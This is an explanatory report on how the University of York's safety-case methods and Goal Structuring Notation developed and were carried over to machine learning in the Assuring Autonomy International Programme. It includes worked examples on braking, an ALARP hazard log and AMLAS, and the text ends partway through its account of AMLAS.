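# How York's safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation shaped the Assuring Autonomy International Programme

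## Where did York's way of arguing safety come from, and how does it work?

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) was a research programme at the University of York that ran for six years from January 2018. It studied how to justify the claim that a robot, an autonomous vehicle or a system built on machine learning is safe enough to use. The University of York (2017) put the budget at £12 million, of which £10 million came from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds research on engineering safety, and £2 million from the university itself. John McDermid, professor of software engineering at York since 1987, directed the programme. The money paid for 26 demonstrator projects, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The first few covered subjects as different as construction machinery in Sweden and medication in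 a Derby intensive care unit.

York held the programme's official launch in July 2018, and that September Tim Kelly, another York professor, gave a public overview of the plans. His *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* listed open problems, including how to see what an AI system has learnt, how to reason about a system that keeps learning in use, and how to assure normal behaviour when safety engineers had traditionally studied failures. In April 2024 the same two partners launched a successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, with McDermid again as director and Ibrahim Habli, also from AAIP, as research director. The funder seems to count the programme and the centre as one undertaking, since Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a single grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028.

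The programme approached these problems with a method from York's High Integrity Systems Engineering group, which had already spent some 25 years working out how to write down the argument that a system is safe. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, a safety case.

### Safety cases

According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003), a safety case must communicate a clear, complete and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Kelly's definition includes "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, so whoever writes the safety case has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable by some stated measure. It specifies the setting because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong one, which Kelly illustrates by inviting the reader to try arguing that a house brick is safe.

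British industries came to safety cases through accidents. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) names three: the fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988, which killed 167 people, and the rail collision at Clapham in London that December, which killed 35. These industries already had safety standards, but they were mostly prescriptive. The regulator wrote rules, on how to construct an installation for instance, and an operator who met them could claim to be safe. Nobody had made designers and operators think through the safety of their whole system. The rules that followed the accidents required an operator to explain why its particular platform or railway was safe enough, and the regulator had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

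The new duty came with little guidance on what a good safety case looks like. Most safety cases were long reports with sections on scope, risk, tests and hazards (a hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm). Kelly found that many contained hundreds of pages of analysis but almost no explanation of what it proved. He wrote that a company could have a document called the Safety Case without having an actual safety case. He reproduced a passage from a real one that refers the reader to one document for its assumptions and to another for "hazard 17", then mentions operating limits that someone will need to introduce while gathering more data. It is hard to tell from the passage whether the hazard is under control.

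Wilson, Kelly and McDermid had described the same problem in 1995, in *Safety Case Development*. They separated the high-level argument from the supporting evidence. A designer might argue that two parallel control channels are enough to make a system safe, so long as the channels fail independently. The evidence would be calculations of hardware failure rates and an analysis showing that no common cause can disable both channels. Without the argument, a reader can't tell why the calculations matter. When they studied industrial safety cases, they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to find the argument, which often turned out to be convincing. They complained about cost, errors introduced during maintenance, and readers having to do the author's work, but were careful not to say that most safety cases of the day were flawed.

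### From Toulmin to goal structures

York's first attempt at a remedy started from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which describes how people justify claims in practice, outside formal logic. A claim rests on grounds, the facts the speaker appeals to. A warrant is the general rule that connects the grounds to the claim, and backing is the reason to trust the warrant. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks the strength of the conclusion, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the conclusion would fail. In Toulmin's best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the ground is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, the backing is the nationality law, and the rebuttal applies if both of Harry's parents were aliens.

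A research-council project named ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager) tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a history the University of York wrote for the national assessment of British research, the scheme did not suit the engineers, who needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction. Toulmin's scheme breaks down a single step of reasoning, while a safety case builds many steps on one another, from "the aircraft is safe" at the top to a particular test result at the bottom.

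The follow-up project, ASAM-II, therefore borrowed from goal-based requirements engineering, in which a designer splits a broad goal for a system into narrower goals until each is concrete enough to build. (KAOS, from Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues, was one such method.) The combination became the Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register, Logica and York Software Engineering were the industrial partners and ran the first trials.

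The notation took some years to settle. McDermid set out the idea in a 1994 paper on SAM, the software tool that the projects were building to draw arguments and connect them to safety analyses. Wilson and colleagues followed in 1995 with a fuller account and a long example. Neither paper defined the symbols precisely, and the University of York concedes that early users such as Rolls-Royce got promising but inconsistent results. Kelly, who had arrived as a research student in 1994, addressed this problem in his doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998, issued as a York report in 1999). He gave the symbols definite meanings and added a step-by-step method for building an argument, which York then taught to engineers. Over the same period Adelard, a London consultancy, developed a parallel notation called Claims-Argument-Evidence, alongside the approach Bishop presented in *A Methodology for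 Safety Case Development* (1998).

### The notation and the six-step method

GSN's users have maintained a common standard for it since 2011. The third version is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for safety engineers. The core notation has six elements.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
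|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, true or false | System X can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim or strategy | All identified system hazards |
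| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for using a goal or strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements of a GSN diagram. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to the narrower goals, strategy or solution that support it. It can also run from a strategy to goals, but never directly from a strategy to evidence. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification.

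An argument in Goal Structuring Notation may not contain loops. No goal may support itself, directly or through a chain of other goals, and no goal may supply its own context. One goal may still support several others, so the argument forms a directed acyclic graph and need not be a tree. Without the rule against loops, an author could argue that the software is reliable because it passed its tests, and that the tests are trustworthy because the software is reliable, and every goal in the diagram would still have support drawn beneath it.

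When an author places two goals beneath a third, they are asserting that the truth of both is enough to establish the third. Strategies only explain that step, so the argument should still stand without them. An assumption holds for the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The examples in the table show how much an argument can depend on an assumption. An argument that engineers have eliminated all hazards covers only the hazards that somebody identified. It therefore depends on the assumption that the list is complete, and nothing in the diagram supports an assumption.

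Kelly's method builds such a structure from the top down. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates it with a fictional factory press.

1. Identify the goal. Here it is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant.
2. State the basis of the goal. The author adds context that points to the design of the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" stays undefined, because the argument underneath is what gives it a meaning.
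3. Choose a strategy. The example has two: deal with every identified operating hazard, and show compliance with every applicable standard.
4. State the basis of the strategy, in this case the list of hazards and the list of standards.
5. Elaborate the strategy into new goals, one for each item on the lists, and go back to step 1 with each of them. One new goal is that the press has sufficient protection against trapping an operator's hands in the drive machinery.
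6. Where a goal is concrete enough to need no further breakdown, cite the evidence. The claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts ends in an inspection report.

Branches end at different depths. The claim next to the one about the cage, that the press will stop safely if someone tampers with it, needs more argument before any evidence can settle it. When no evidence exists for a bottom-level claim, the author has to weaken the claim to what the available evidence shows, then work back up the structure to see which higher claims must be weakened too.

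The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true. An arrow from a goal to a test report records the author's opinion that the report is enough. GSN does help readers see which claims to question. In one of the GSN standard's diagrams, the main protection system has safety integrity level 4, the most demanding grade, and the backup has level 2. A reviewer can see that allocation and ask for the reasons.

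### A worked example: computer-aided braking

In 1995, Wilson and colleagues published an example in which a safety argument changes a design before the system is built. The system is an experimental computer-aided brake for a road vehicle, and the top goal is "Provide Safe Computer Aided Braking System". A strategy of formulating general design principles breaks this goal into four narrower ones: the system should offer alternative braking mechanisms at different levels of sophistication, tolerate faults, be highly available, and have no single point of failure that leads to a hazard.

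The design they adopted to meet these goals has three braking algorithms. BASIC applies the same pressure to every wheel, in proportion to the pressure and travel of the pedal. ENHANCED1 provides anti-lock braking based on axle loads, and ENHANCED2 provides full anti-lock braking on each wheel. A process called IN reads the sensors and passes values to all three. MONITOR then takes the output of ENHANCED2 if there is one, otherwise that of ENHANCED1, and if neither is available, that of BASIC. Finally, OUT turns the chosen pressure into commands for the brakes.

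The next step is to search for hazards using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique chemical engineers devised for process plants. The analyst takes every flow in the system and asks what would happen if it went wrong in each of several standard ways. The braking design has 11 data flows, and six guide words describe how each could go wrong: omission (the data never arrive), commission (they arrive when they should not), early, late, a wrong value that the system could detect, and a wrong value that it could not. This gives 66 deviations to check. The SAM tool generated the list from the design model, so the list covers every flow in the model but would miss any flow the designers had left out.

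The study found seven hazards, most arising from deviations in the final command to the brakes. Three rank as catastrophic: no braking at all, wheels locking up, and brakes that come on or off unexpectedly. One of the four lesser hazards is "inappropriate control", meaning braking out of proportion to what the driver demands. To find its causes, the analysts drew a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the hazard and works down through AND and OR gates to basic failures.

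Inappropriate control occurs if a wrong value gets through from ENHANCED1 (event 2 in the tree), from ENHANCED2 (event 3) or from BASIC. The first two need no help. BASIC's value counts only when the better algorithms have nothing to offer, so the third route requires that ENHANCED1 has failed to deliver a value (event 5), that ENHANCED2 has failed to deliver a value (event 6), and that BASIC has delivered a wrong one. BASIC can go wrong in four ways: corrupted memory (10), failure of the CAN bus, which is the vehicle's data network (11), failure of a sensor (12), or a fault in the algorithm (13). In symbols, the hazard occurs when

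2 OR 3 OR [5 AND 6 AND (10 OR 11 OR 12 OR 13)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the hazard:

2 OR 3 OR (5 AND 6 AND 10) OR (5 AND 6 AND 11) OR (5 AND 6 AND 12) OR (5 AND 6 AND 13).

That makes six cut sets, four with three events each and two with only one. Suppose, for illustration, that every event has a probability of one in a thousand and is independent of the others. Each three-event set then has a probability of one in a billion, and the two single events, at about two in a thousand together, make up almost all the risk. Wilson and colleagues gave no probabilities and did not recommend treating software failure in that way. A cut set with one event is also a single point of failure, which the fourth design goal had ruled out, so the sophisticated algorithms were the weak spot.

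The analysis therefore produces new safety goals. The first two are that ENHANCED1 and ENHANCED2 should each "fail silent", which means delivering nothing when they cannot deliver a correct value. This turns event 2 into event 5 and event 3 into event 6. A silent algorithm does no harm on its own, because MONITOR moves to the next one. The remaining four cut sets all involve BASIC, the last resort, so the third goal is that BASIC should have high integrity. A further proposed strategy is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of BASIC run side by side and their outputs go to a vote.

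A sceptical reader can question the argument further. A vote protects against corrupted memory in one copy, but if all three copies run the same program, they share any mistake in it. Failing silent requires an algorithm to detect its own errors, which it can't do when a sensor reading is false but plausible, the undetectable wrong value of the HAZOP. Each of these doubts adds a goal that needs its own argument and evidence. The published example is an extract from a longer one of more than 50 pages, and a real system would need hundreds. It was meant to illustrate the method, not to assess braking systems.

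Some of the symbols in the braking diagrams are no longer part of GSN's core notation. In 1995 GSN had separate elements for models (the design diagrams a goal refers to), constraints (here the motor industry's software guidelines and the company's quality procedures), criteria, choices and stakeholders. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group now discourages all five. A suitably worded context element can replace each of them except the choice, which remains in the extension for reusable argument patterns.

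The wording of goals has also changed, and this probably matters more. In 1995 a goal was defined as a requirement to meet, so it could be an instruction such as "Provide Safe Computer Aided Braking System". Under the 2021 standard a goal has to be a statement, so this one would now be that the braking system is acceptably safe, which a reader can dispute.

By 1995, Wilson and colleagues had noticed that companies building similar systems repeated much of the same material from one safety case to the next but had no systematic way to reuse it. They thought an explicit goal structure was the first step towards developing one, but reuse was still future work.

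## How did York make safety arguments reusable and apply them to software?

Kelly and McDermid (1997), in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, took up the problem of reuse that Wilson and colleagues had left open. Engineers were copying text from one project's safety case into the next, and Kelly and McDermid proposed safety case patterns as a more systematic form of reuse. A pattern is a reusable safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Filling in the blanks is called instantiating the pattern.

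A year later, Kelly and McDermid explained in *Safety Case Patterns* that the main danger of copying an argument is that it may depend on something that is no longer true. For example, an argument that a pump is safe because an operator stands next to it would be wrong in the safety case for an unattended plant, though it would still sound plausible. If the original argument contained a mistake, there is no record of where it was copied. Engineers also miss chances to reuse good arguments and don't record why an argument worked. Kelly and McDermid reported what they had seen in industry and gave no figures for how often these problems occurred.

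### Safety case patterns

The idea of a pattern came from the architect Christopher Alexander, who tried to write down what makes some buildings and streets pleasant to use so that others could build similar ones. In his account, a "living" courtyard has people walking through it, something to look at from the seat, such as a fountain, and an opening that lets in light and a view. A "dead" one has three solid walls and no second exit, so nobody has a reason to go in. Programmers applied the idea to software design, and the book *Design Patterns* (1995), by Erich Gamma and three colleagues, gave them a standard set of headings for describing a pattern.

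Kelly and McDermid combined those headings with GSN. They needed new symbols because GSN could only show the argument for one system. Curly brackets mark a blank, as in "{System X} is safe". A solid ball on an arrow means that the author should repeat whatever lies below it, for example once per hazard. A choice symbol shows alternative ways to support a goal. A mark under a goal means that it is undeveloped, so somebody still has to supply its argument or evidence.

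Their simplest example uses all four. The top goal is that {System X} is safe, and below it is a goal for each safety-related function, that {Function Y} is safe. The author must also claim either that the functions are independent of one another or that they interact only in harmless ways. For a system with three functions, this gives three goals about functions and one about interactions, all still undeveloped. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group now tells authors to fill or remove every such symbol before delivering a finished argument, unless they attach a table of the data that fills the blanks.

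An engineer can copy a diagram with blanks into the wrong project as easily as a paragraph of text. Kelly and McDermid therefore insisted that every pattern come with a written description of its purpose, where it does and does not apply, what information an author needs before starting, what work remains afterwards, and which mistakes to watch for.

### The ALARP pattern

Kelly's pattern for the ALARP principle, drafted in February 1997, leaves much for an author to add. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The principle is widely used in Britain and requires a company to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The pattern's top goal is that the system's hazards have been addressed in accordance with ALARP. Three goals support it: no intolerable risks are present, all tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and the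 remaining risks are negligible.

Here is an invented hazard log for a motorised factory gate. In this example a risk is intolerable if the yearly chance of a serious injury is above 1 in 1,000, negligible if it is below 1 in 1,000,000, and tolerable otherwise.

| Hazard (invented) | Yearly chance of serious injury | Class |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the gate closes on a person | 1 in 50 | Intolerable |
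| H2: the gate moves while a technician is repairing it | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable |
| H3: someone touches the hot motor casing | 1 in 5,000,000 | Negligible |

The author could cite the log itself as evidence that no intolerable risk is present only if the log had never contained one. Because it contained H1, the author has to show that the company has either eliminated the hazard, which here would mean having no gate, or reduced the risk. Suppose the company fits a pressure-sensitive edge that makes the gate reverse, and tests and a fault tree put the new risk at 1 in 10,000. H1 is then tolerable, and the author has to argue about it again, in the same way as H2.

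For H2 the author needs three claims. One is that the hazard comes with some benefit: technicians need the power on to test the motor, and the maintenance procedure is the evidence. Another is that the company has taken measures to reduce the risk, such as a lockable switch with an inspection report. The last is that reducing the risk further would be disproportionately expensive. Say that a second interlock costs £3,000 and halves the risk to 1 in 40,000 a year. Over a life of 20 years it prevents

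20 × (1/20,000 − 1/40,000) = 0.0005 serious injuries,

which works out at £6 million for each injury avoided. If the company defines "disproportionate" as more than £5 million, the claim holds. At a price of £2,000 the figure would be £4 million, and the company would have to fit the interlock.

H3 needs only a risk analysis showing that the risk is negligible, perhaps based on temperature measurements and an estimate of how often people touch the casing.

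The answer for H2 depended on a threshold that the pattern does not define. Regulators and standards usually define the risk classes. Where they don't, safety engineers have to work out the definitions, partly by talking to customers. Kelly warns about gaps between classes, which would leave a hazard outside all three branches, and about projects with no agreed point at which to stop reducing risk. The "Examples" section of the published version was still marked "TBD".

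### Arguments from process and from product

Engineers can estimate how often brake pipes will fail from corrosion, but software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. This makes it hard to establish failure rates for software, especially the very low rates that safety requires. Most standards dealt with this by regulating how developers work. They set an integrity level for the software and recommended techniques for each level, so a developer could argue that the software was safe enough because the team had used the techniques for, say, level 4.

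In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly doubted that software built to a given level necessarily achieves it. It is often impossible to tell, because investigators have trouble detecting software failures in accidents and companies keep failure data to themselves. The paper also cited an analysis of code from the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft as evidence that software built by an approved process sometimes falls short.

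They proposed arguing from the product itself. An author classifies each way the software could contribute to a hazard, using much the same guide words as the 1995 braking study. The author then argues that the failure cannot occur, that it is rare enough, or that something else in the system will detect and handle it. For example, an analysis of the longest time the code can take to run would help to show that a late output cannot occur, as would evidence that the inputs arrive on time and that the processor schedules the task correctly. To argue that the system handles late outputs, the author could point to a watchdog timer, which reacts when a program takes too long.

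The development process still matters in this scheme because it supports the direct evidence. A timing analysis, for example, is worth little if the team ran it on the wrong version of the code. Weaver and colleagues recommended replacing integrity levels with at least two independent items of evidence for every safety-critical goal, preferably from different kinds of technique, such as running the program and analysing its source code. They called their views "rather unconventional" and said the framework still needed validation. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had already used an early version of the ideas in a standard for air traffic software.

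### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly's *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013) set out four principles covering what any software safety argument has to establish, plus a fifth that applies across the other four. They drew the principles from existing standards and good practice, and illustrated each with real cases.

**Principle 1** is that developers must define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards. A general demand for correct software is too vague. For example, some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. Developers have to identify that failure before they can write a requirement to prevent it.

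**Principle 2** is that developers must preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones. Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in September 1993. The Airbus A320 was supposed to deploy its spoilers and thrust reversers only on the ground, which was a sound requirement. In simplified terms, the software treated the aircraft as on the ground only if each main landing gear carried a load of more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers only, the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with weight on one gear, whose wheels slid on the water without reaching that speed. Neither condition held, so the software held back the spoilers and thrust reversers, as its detailed requirements specified. The aircraft ran off the runway, and two of the 70 people aboard died.

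**Principle 3** is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the lander's software shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

**Principle 4** requires developers to identify and mitigate hazardous software behaviour, including behaviour that arises from their own design decisions. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it and used a backup. But the software lost its record of the fault whenever it restarted, so when the backup also failed, it started using the broken accelerometer again.

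**Principle 4+1** is that confidence that the other four principles are met should match the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection system. Because the two can be expected to fail independently, the software needs less evidence than it would without the backup.

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly found that the main standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment cover Principle 3 well. The standards give the least attention to analysing the hazards of a software design as it develops, which Principle 4 requires. The accidents are good evidence that neglecting any of the principles is dangerous, but they can't show that the list is complete.

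### The software pattern catalogue

York already had patterns for arguments of this kind. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly presented five patterns that link into a single argument. They built on an earlier catalogue from Weaver's doctoral thesis, which they thought focused too narrowly on known failures and was too rigid for new technologies. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) then showed where each principle appears in the argument.

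In their example, the hazard is "incorrect altitude displayed". Using the top-level pattern, the author lists every way the software could contribute to it, such as by supplying a wrong value or failing to pass a value on. Each contribution gets its own goal, which covers Principle 1. Another pattern follows that goal down through the tiers of the design, for instance from requirements to architecture, detailed design and code. At each tier the author argues that the safety requirements keep their original intent (Principle 2) and that the design has not introduced new hazards (Principle 4), with a separate pattern for each argument. Evidence that the software meets a requirement (Principle 3) can be added at any tier. The fifth pattern is a variant that groups the requirements by part of the design.

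A software team can't establish on its own that the list of system hazards is complete, so the safety case for the whole system needs to support that assumption.

In 2011, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried the patterns on two real systems, as described in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*. They wanted to know whether the patterns were easy to apply, flexible, and focused on how software contributes to hazards, and whether people could easily judge if the resulting argument was sufficient.

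The first system was the Wildcat, a prototype driverless all-terrain vehicle from BAE Systems. It normally navigates by GPS. When it loses the signal, it estimates its position from motion sensors. In a long tunnel, for example, the error in that estimate can grow without limit until the vehicle hits something. The existing requirement was to keep to the last good path until the signal returned. It did not specify what the software might do wrong, so the researchers had to restate it as the hazard contribution that the software fails to plan a safe path without GPS. More detailed requirements followed, including one to stop the vehicle after 30 seconds without a signal, which created a new risk that an enemy could capture the stranded vehicle. The argument covered part of one hazard and stopped where supporting evidence would normally be presented.

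The second was an aircraft avionics system with two main software components. A Controller carried out the system's functions, and a Safety Monitor vetoed any critical output that would violate a set of formally defined safety properties. Using the patterns, the team asked at every tier whether there was direct evidence for those properties. System tests provided it, but unit tests did not, because they compared the code with its detailed design, which nobody had shown to capture the safety properties. The team had also looked for new kinds of failure only at the architecture tier. The developers remarked that much of their effort went into general assurance work that did not address any specific contribution to a hazard.

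These findings are useful, and a reviewer could easily miss the gap in the unit tests. But York designed the patterns, carried out the studies and judged the results. The studies did not include a comparison with engineers working without the patterns, so nobody knows how many of the gaps an ordinary review would have caught. The claim that the patterns are easy to use is based largely on the Wildcat researchers, who were new to them but were still researchers. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues themselves asked for clearer instructions, particularly for large systems.

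### Confidence arguments

The gap in the avionics evidence is what York calls an assurance deficit, something the engineers don't know that keeps them from being fully confident in a claim. Every safety case has assurance deficits. Safety case writers used to deal with them inside the main argument, next to the claims about hazards. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues thought this was why so many arguments rambled. Writers included almost anything because it might have some bearing on safety.

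They split the argument in two. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards, and a separate confidence argument gives the reasons to trust the safety argument. The confidence argument attaches at assurance claim points, which are small black rectangles on the arrows of the GSN diagram. If the arrow connects two levels of goals, the author has to show that the lower goals are enough to establish the higher one. If it leads to a context element, such as a hazard list, the author has to show that the list is the right one and free of errors. If it leads to an item of evidence, the author has to show that the evidence is trustworthy and suited to the claim.

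Their example is an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument refers to the pump's design document as context, and the claim point on that arrow marks the need to show that the document describes the real pump. One possible deficit is that the word processor corrupted the file. The confidence argument against this is that nobody has reported such faults in the program, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a discrepancy anyway. Another possible deficit is that a patient has altered the pump. The argument against this is that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's internal checks would probably detect it. In both cases the second reason is much stronger, because an absence of reports means little unless somebody would have noticed and reported the problem.

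When a deficit is too serious to accept, engineers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent line of argument or collect more evidence. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that a large safety argument has too many arrows to give each its own confidence argument, and suggested starting with the claims that matter most for reducing risk. Claim points became part of the GSN standard in 2021. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) proposed similar points for linking the design argument to arguments about safety in operation.

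### Modules and reuse

Large systems raise another difficulty, because different companies often write different parts of the safety case. *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, describes how York divided an argument into modules. Each module has an interface that lists its claims, its assumptions and its dependencies on other modules, and a contract records how one module supports another. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives an example of a contract that fails. One module requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the module that supports it covers only Monday to Friday. The combined argument is invalid even if the weekday evidence is perfect.

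Patterns were meant to spread good arguments, but few published reports describe one organisation reusing another's patterns. Companies may well do so without reporting it, since safety cases are often confidential. The Safety Critical Systems Club keeps a public online catalogue of 24 patterns, most of them from York. It compiled them from earlier publications, warns that some need updating to the current GSN standard, and asks readers to send in more. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed the literature on design and argument patterns and found a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about system safety. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins argues that practice will gain most from a better process for producing safety cases, in which engineers actively look for ways the system might be unsafe, and less from new notations and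 tools.

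## How were the arguments carried over to machine learning and autonomy?

In 2003, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly drew York's first safety argument for machine learning, using GSN to make the argument for neural networks. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through many simple units with weighted connections between them, and it learns by adjusting the weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers already used neural networks in medicine, process control and defence, but mostly to advise a person, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for letting one do a safety-critical job.

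### Four criteria for a neural network

The top goal in Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* is that a network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical setting. Four goals support it:

1. The network maps inputs to outputs correctly. It may learn only part of the intended function, provided that engineers can identify and control the hazards of that part.
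2. Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so further learning must not spoil a response that was previously right.
3. It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. It could detect and suppress them, for example. Kurd and Kelly made this goal optional, depending on the application.
4. It does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the input. One possible safeguard is a monitor that keeps the output within fixed bounds.

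All four goals were undeveloped, and the paper only sketched the arguments that might go beneath them. Researchers at the time judged a network by its overall error on test examples, and they had found ways to lower that error, such as combining several networks built by different methods. The paper's main point was that a low overall error was not enough evidence of safety. A network that is wrong 1% of the time might make harmless mistakes or might fail on exactly the inputs that cause accidents, and an overall error rate doesn't distinguish the two. Kurd and Kelly wanted engineers to analyse the inside of the network as well as test it.

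Ordinary networks did not allow that, so Kurd and Kelly designed one that did. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007) describes a constrained network whose behaviour engineers can express as fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "high" instead of sharp cut-offs. A hazard analysis supplies limits on the network's behaviour, and the safety argument shows that these limits prevent the failures that matter. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005) had already applied the approach to a jet engine controller that adapts as the engine wears. The engine was simulated, so the results are evidence that the idea is workable, but weak evidence of how it would perform in a real engine.

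If the constraints are too tight, the network loses the adaptability that made it attractive. As one compromise, Kurd and Kelly mentioned letting the network learn during development but not after deployment.

### What deep learning broke

Constraining a network in this way requires rules that a person can read. Modern deep networks have far too many weights to yield such rules, and their inputs are enormous. A single frame of high-definition video contains more than six million numbers (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

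Developers now specify the software differently too. In supervised learning, they collect pairs of inputs and correct answers, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). They assume that some unknown function f produced the answers, and training adjusts a second function, h, to approximate it. Nobody writes f down. For example, developers use a few thousand labelled photographs of stop signs instead of a detailed specification of what a stop sign looks like.

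York's software arguments do not transfer easily to machine learning because they relied on checking each safety requirement at every tier from the design to the code. There are no such tiers between a requirement like "recognise stop signs" and the trained weights. A reviewer can read a program and notice a missing case, but can't do the same with a list of weights. Jia, McDermid and colleagues also note in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that established safety methods assume a sequence from requirements to design, implementation and testing, whereas machine learning developers repeat a loop of gathering data, training and evaluating.

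### The retinal diagnosis pattern

AAIP's researchers began adapting the argument to machine learning with a medical example. In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli wrote an assurance case (a category that includes safety cases) for a system that diagnoses retinal disease and recommends referrals. They wanted the case to explain the clinical context and the sources of uncertainty, not just report that the system met or exceeded a performance measure.

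Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli turned this into a first argument pattern in 2019. The pattern kept a claim about the model's performance but added confidence arguments to support it. For example, a high diagnostic score is weak evidence unless the test scans resemble those the clinic will produce.

A year later, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, changed the central claim. The developer now had to show that the model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating context, and those requirements had to come from an analysis of the whole system's hazards. The revised pattern needs confidence arguments for the requirements, operating environment, model, development data, test data and verification results.

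Each confidence argument lists the properties that the item should have and the work done to achieve them. Data, for instance, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. If a component must handle scans from UK hospitals, completeness could require data from all four models of MRI machine in use there, and the evidence would be that the training set includes scans from all four. A single scan from the fourth model would meet that requirement, so the developer also needs to show balance, meaning enough examples of each kind.

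### AMLAS

AAIP published its full method in February 2021 in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues. AMLAS is a process for building a safety case for an ML component, meaning a trained model and the hardware and software it runs on. At the end of each of its six stages, the developer fills in an argument pattern. The table is based on the current version, by Paterson and colleagues.

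| Stage | What goes in | What the developer produces | What the developer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for the model, with validation results | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's, and the model satisfies them |
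| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; separate development, internal test and verification data; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | A trained model, a log of development decisions and internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a justification of the data | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development |
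| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; details of the target hardware and software | A log of assumptions, a validation report and integration test results | The component still satisfies its safety requirements inside the real system |

The stages run alongside development, and the developer may have to return to one stage after a bad result in another. For example, if verification shows that a model fails in fog, the team may need more foggy images or a different requirement.

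The 2021 guidance illustrates the first two stages with a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In Stage 1, the object detector is required to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. This requirement is not specific to machine learning and would apply equally to a hand-programmed detector.

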